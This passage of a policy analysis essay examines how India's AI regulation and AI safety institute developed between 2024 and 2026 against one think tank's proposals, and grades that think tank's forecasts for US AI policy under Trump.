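Eight days before the paper appeared, Mohanty and Sahu had argued more bluntly for waiting. In their chapter "AI in India: Regulate or Wait?", in the compendium by Bhandari and colleagues, they concluded that "now is not the right time to regulate". They found no clear justification for new AI regulations and warned that duplicate provisions would bring more cases to overburdened courts. In the longer paper they softened this position, accepting that India needed some new rules, though the scope of those rules was still disputed.

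Ajay Kumar took the opposite view in the same compendium, arguing that legislation was essential for people to trust AI. Britain, Singapore and Japan had adopted broad principles and left developers free to interpret them, while the EU had set specific obligations. Kumar preferred specific rules for India, given the country's "current awareness of AI governance", and wanted a committee under a retired Supreme Court judge to draft the law.

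Kumar did not explain his remark about awareness, but he presumably meant that companies new to the subject need instructions more than principles. Mohanty and Sahu also worried about inexperience but drew the opposite conclusion, because they thought officials did not yet know enough to write good instructions. Kumar's proposal would have given companies more certainty, but he did not say how a state with weak enforcement would apply the law.

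### What the government did

A year later, on 5 November 2025, the government released MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It recommended voluntary measures, some of which might later become compulsory, and an urgent review of existing laws. It also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary, which counts against permission rules like the one in the March 2024 advisory.

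The committee was more specific than Mohanty and Sahu about liability. It thought Section 79 immunity probably did not extend to many AI systems that generate or modify content, and it wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to settle the matter. It also identified a gap in India's law restricting prenatal tests, which aims to prevent sex-selective abortion. The committee wanted that law reviewed because someone could use AI to determine the sex of a fetus from radiology images.

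Some of its other proposals differ from the 2024 roadmap. It proposed that the Principal Scientific Adviser chair a new AI Governance Group, whereas Mohanty and Sahu had wanted the Prime Minister's Office or the security council's secretariat to coordinate. It left out the general reserve power they had proposed. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which organizations could report problems without fear of penalties. These reports would supply some of the missing evidence of harm. It suggested that the government endorse or certify companies that adopt voluntary safeguards, which is close to what the 2024 paper calls co-regulation.

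Mohanty was one of the eleven members of the drafting committee, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Sahu was not a member. The committee cited their joint paper, apparently as a source for its list of AI risks, which consists of the paper's five categories plus national security. An annex to the guidelines also repeats all six examples from the paper's table of applicable laws, with the same statutes, and adds one about securities trading. Both documents misname India's child protection statute as the "Prevention" instead of the "Protection" of Children from Sexual Offences Act. The committee evidently took this material from the paper or from a draft common to both documents.

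None of this shows that the paper changed government policy. MeitY had favoured light-touch regulation before Mohanty and Sahu published it, and the committee was revising another group's draft to take account of more than 2,500 public submissions.

Mohanty and Sahu had wanted the government to spend a waiting period gathering evidence. The guidelines came out about two weeks before that period ended, and the evidence had still not been produced. Work had begun on finding gaps in the rules for finance, but the committee still listed a national gap analysis and an Indian risk classification as work to be done.

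Binding rules on deepfakes followed on 10 February 2026, when MeitY used its existing powers under the IT Act to extend platforms' existing duties to AI-generated content, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). The rules took effect ten days later. Companies must label synthetic content and remove unlawful material within three hours of a flag, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) adds that the labels must come with permanent metadata. Unlike the March 2024 advisory, these rules followed a public consultation on an October 2025 draft.

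This took the form of the targeted amendment that Mohanty and Sahu had recommended for deepfakes, but it went well beyond clarification because labelling and the three-hour deadline are new duties. Their test does not cleanly separate clarifying existing law from imposing new duties, since a ministry can impose heavy obligations by amending rules under an old statute. The deadline is also severe, because a platform with three hours to decide whether a video is fraud or satire has good reason to remove it to avoid the risk.

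The amendment answers part of the liability question. Intermediaries that provide tools for making synthetic content must label it, according to DSCI's *Analysis IT (Intermediary Liability and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). In the investment fraud example, the maker of the video generator would have a duty to label the video, provided it counts as an intermediary. But the definition of synthetic content covers only audio and visual material, so liability remains uncertain if a chatbot gives the same fraudulent advice in writing.

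Work on other gaps went more slowly. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It had still not prepared the second paper in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

By then the ministry had changed its mind about a new law. When it launched the guidelines, its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, had stressed using existing legislation "wherever possible". In July 2026 he said that existing law had been enough to deal with the first concerns about AI, including deepfakes, but that new threats might require a new statute (Rakesh Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Krishnan attributed the change to advances in the technology and did not mention a completed gap analysis.

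In October, the IT minister promised the consultation paper and said industry would have a key role in regulation, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). That could mean co-regulation, which Mohanty and Sahu had wanted to see working elsewhere first. The paper was still overdue in early December, and it was unclear whether the ministry had in mind the kind of comprehensive law they had opposed or something closer to the limited powers they had requested.

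## AI safety institutes and the forecast for American policy

In their 2024 roadmap, Mohanty and Sahu included a national AI safety institute (AISI), a public body that tests AI systems, researches their risks and advises government. They gave it four jobs: basic research, safety testing, training, and cooperation with similar institutes abroad. They also wanted it to help ministries classify risks and find gaps in existing law.

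Mohanty and Sahu listed the institute under "independent expertise" and dealt with enforcement separately. The institute would test how a system behaves, and a regulator would decide whether the company had broken a rule. A company risks less by showing an unreleased model to testers who cannot issue fines, but testers without legal powers see only what companies choose to show them. Mohanty and Sahu did not discuss this trade-off, or say whether the institute should be independent of the government, the industry or both. They relayed experts' warning that its scope and structure needed careful thought, but proposed no structure themselves.

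### What their colleagues wanted

Sahu had no part in two earlier Carnegie India essays on the subject. In one of them, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (June 2024), Mohanty and Tejas Bharadwaj, another analyst there, made the case for an Indian institute. They showed that bodies with similar names had quite different powers. Britain's institute had already tested five models but could not regulate anyone, while the EU's AI Office could enforce the AI Act. The American institute belonged to a standards agency, and Singapore had given the role to an existing university centre.

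Ten countries and the EU, but not India, had agreed in Seoul that May to form an international network of institutes. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that an institute of its own would keep India in the discussion. They also expected companies to support the idea, because a country that can test AI well has less need for burdensome rules. They did not propose a design for the institute, and asked the government to bring the interested parties together.

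Some executives and officials were unconvinced. They asked Rudra Chaudhuri, then the centre's director, whether the institute would become another regulatory bureaucracy, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) therefore proposed instead a hub at a university or startup incubator, where technologists from Kenya, Germany or Nauru could work on farming, water and health with cheap computing power and open-source models. The hub would stay out of domestic regulation and need not even be called an institute.

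Chaudhuri's hub would ease fears of bureaucracy, but he did not explain who in it would test a dangerous model. People who build a crop advice tool are seldom the best people to look for its faults. The proposal that Mohanty and Sahu published two months later was much closer to the June essay. It centred on testing and included no role in product development.

### The institute India announced

Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote in late 2025 that India's institute dated from March 2024, but government documents contradict this. The cabinet approved the institute's parent program, the IndiaAI Mission, that month, which may explain the error. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether the institute would be an adviser or a regulator. The reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence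 Safety Institute* (2024), described India's AI programs and international rankings at length. On the institute, it reported only a consultation about its scope and operating model.

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). The next day, IndiaAI's official article *India Takes the Lead* (2025) still said the institute "will be set up".

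Later official statements are inconsistent about whether the institute had been set up. In the November 2025 guidelines, MeitY's top civil servant wrote that the mission "has instituted" it. Three months later, a MeitY summary listed it among the new bodies that the guidelines recommended establishing. In March 2026 a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already at work. On 7 October 2026, however, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, referred to its formal establishment as still to come, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, the Hindustan Times had run an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute was therefore announced in January 2025 but had not been formally founded by October 2026.

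The institute has a hub-and-spoke structure. The IndiaAI Mission runs the hub, which Ray described as virtual, and universities, research bodies and companies join by taking on projects. This resembles Chaudhuri's network more than a central laboratory. It also puts the institute inside the program that subsidizes computing power and funds Indian AI models, and Shrivastava is both a manager of the mission and a senior MeitY official. The arrangement falls short of independent expertise, since the institute might have to report that a model funded by its own parent program was unsafe.

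The first eight projects are older than the institute. They appear in the December 2024 reply to O'Brien, six weeks before Vaishnaw's announcement. They include:

- a method for making a model forget particular training data, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur
- ways to reduce bias in healthcare systems, at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur
- an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation, by Civic Data Labs
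- a framework for assessing the risks and transparency of large language models, by Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, and the Telecommunication Engineering Center

A second call for proposals covered subjects including watermarks, deepfake detection and tools for stress-testing models. Ray counted thirteen projects in late 2025. Shrivastava gave the same number about a year later and said the mission would add more once the institute was formally established.

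The projects fit two of the 2024 paper's risk categories well, discrimination and transparency failures. India had made less progress on testing. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that the country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", a standard set of tests for comparing models. Foreign benchmarks may miss local problems. For example, a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Tamil, which only testing in Tamil would reveal.

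The November 2025 guidelines answered O'Brien's question by giving the institute an advisory role and leaving enforcement powers with sector regulators. Its tasks are to do research, draft standards, develop testing methods and guide regulators and companies. A government white paper quoted by New Kerala calls it the primary centre for evaluating and testing AI systems across sectors. But MeitY's summary of the guidelines mentions no power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so the institute would depend on companies' goodwill.

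The separation of expertise from enforcement matches what Mohanty and Sahu recommended, though the government was already consulting on an institute when they published their paper. MeitY has created a second source of advice, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The ministry's secretary chairs it, and its members include academics and three industry associations, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

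### What Sahu and Mohanty expected from Trump

International cooperation was one of the institute's four jobs, and much of it depended on the United States, which had just elected Donald Trump to a second term. Sahu and Mohanty (2024) set out what they expected from him in *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?*, published on 18 December 2024, a month before he took office.

Sahu and Mohanty expected Trump to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as he had promised. The order required federal agencies to test their AI and report on how they used it, and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sahu and Mohanty thought the repeal might lead India to reconsider its own approach, since India had looked to the order as a model. A month earlier, they had themselves recommended that India copy the order's requirement for agencies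 to report how their sectors use AI.

They thought companies were unlikely to abandon the voluntary safety commitments they had made under Biden, because testing a model before release made business sense anyway. Companies might, however, feel less pressure to be open about their governance or to accept outside audits. Export controls on China would probably gain momentum. The American AISI looked secure because both parties supported it and because, without it, foreign institutes might end up evaluating American models. The international network "may remain functional" despite Trump's dislike of multilateral bodies.

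The essay also proposes dividing up the work of testing, an idea the authors credit to discussions at a Carnegie India event in Bengaluru. The American institute would help evaluate "upstream" foundation models, and India would assess "downstream" applications in local conditions. For example, American testers might check whether a model can help someone write malicious software, and Indian testers would check whether a medical chatbot built on it gives sound advice in Marathi.

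This would use each country's strengths, since the leading developers are mostly American and Indian testers know the local languages and users. But India would depend on another government to learn about the most serious risks. The two kinds of testing are also hard to separate, because a company that adapts a foundation model for its own product can weaken the safeguards that the upstream testers approved, and a new version of the model can change every application built on it. Indian testers would therefore need regular access to the American results, and the essay does not explain how they would get it.

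### How the forecasts fared

| Forecast, December 2024 | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump repeals Biden's AI order | He revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Held |
| Companies keep most voluntary commitments | The largest developers went on testing models before release | Too vague to score as a whole |
| Less pressure for outside audits | Six companies agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors | Failed by late 2026 |
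| Trump supports the broad goals of Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI | American leadership and military use of AI remained priorities | Too vague to score |
| Export controls on China tighten | The administration tightened chip controls in April 2025, then loosened them from July | Failed after a few months |
| The American AISI is secure | It survived with a new name and a different mission | Half right |
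| The international network may keep working | It continued under a new name | Held, but "may" risked little |

The repeal was the easiest of these to predict because it was in Trump's election manifesto. The forecast about voluntary commitments is hard to judge because Sahu and Mohanty named only one commitment, security testing, and did not say how many companies would have to break their commitments for the forecast to be wrong.

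The essay's forecast on export controls gave high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as an example of a possible new restriction, but the Biden administration had already restricted sales of it to China on 2 December, sixteen days before the essay appeared. The Trump administration did go further in April 2025, when it required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed course in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the United States received a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications for such sales case by case. In May 2025 the department had also dropped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, including India.

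Sahu and Mohanty had expected competition with China to push policy in one direction. The administration also wanted American companies to sell more abroad, and it often put that aim first in its policy on chips.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models, focusing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also evaluates foreign AI systems and is meant to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Sahu and Mohanty's reasoning holds up better here than their forecast. They had argued that an "America First" government would want its own testers so that foreigners did not judge American models, and the new mission is close to that. But the centre's duty to resist other countries' rules makes it a more awkward partner for India than the one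 they had in mind.

In December 2025 the international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Sahu and Mohanty had cited India's participation as a sign of the network's growing influence, but India was not one of its ten founding members.

### From deregulation to control over releases

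The essay does not cover the largest change in American policy. Sahu and Mohanty wrote that "all indications" pointed to deregulation. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

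That description is reasonable. If a department can force a company to withdraw a model after release, the company has good reason to get the department's agreement beforehand, whatever the order says about licences. The arrangement partly resembles the permission rule that India issued in March 2024 and dropped within weeks. It is also opaque, and in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

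Pressure for outside audits also returned. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed commitments with Trump to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The essay covers deregulation and national security under separate headings, as if Trump could pursue both without conflict. In 2026 the government used a national security power to control what a private company could release. The essay comes close to anticipating this in a passage on the Bengaluru event, where participants warned that American export controls could hurt India even when aimed at another country, and that controls on open-source models would endanger Indian developers who build on them. They also said that controls are hard to apply to a model already distributed.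 Anthropic's models were easier to restrict because the company runs them on servers it controls and can switch off access. A business that had built a product on either model would have lost access to that model for nineteen days.

The change in Washington affected the debate in India, but in the opposite direction to the one Sahu and Mohanty had suggested. In July 2026 the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that the United States had been the loudest voice against AI regulation and was now regulating access to some frontier models, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He took this as evidence of a growing global belief that AI needs rules. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted India to write its own rules.

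India still had little say over the testing of the models it used. In August, the Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) treated the most advanced AI as a geopolitical risk and called for stronger evaluation in India. In late September, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected that the two leading powers should not settle the rules without India and other countries. The division of labour discussed in Bengaluru would have given India a part in the testing, but by then the American government was keeping its testing framework secret and India had yet to formally set up its institute.
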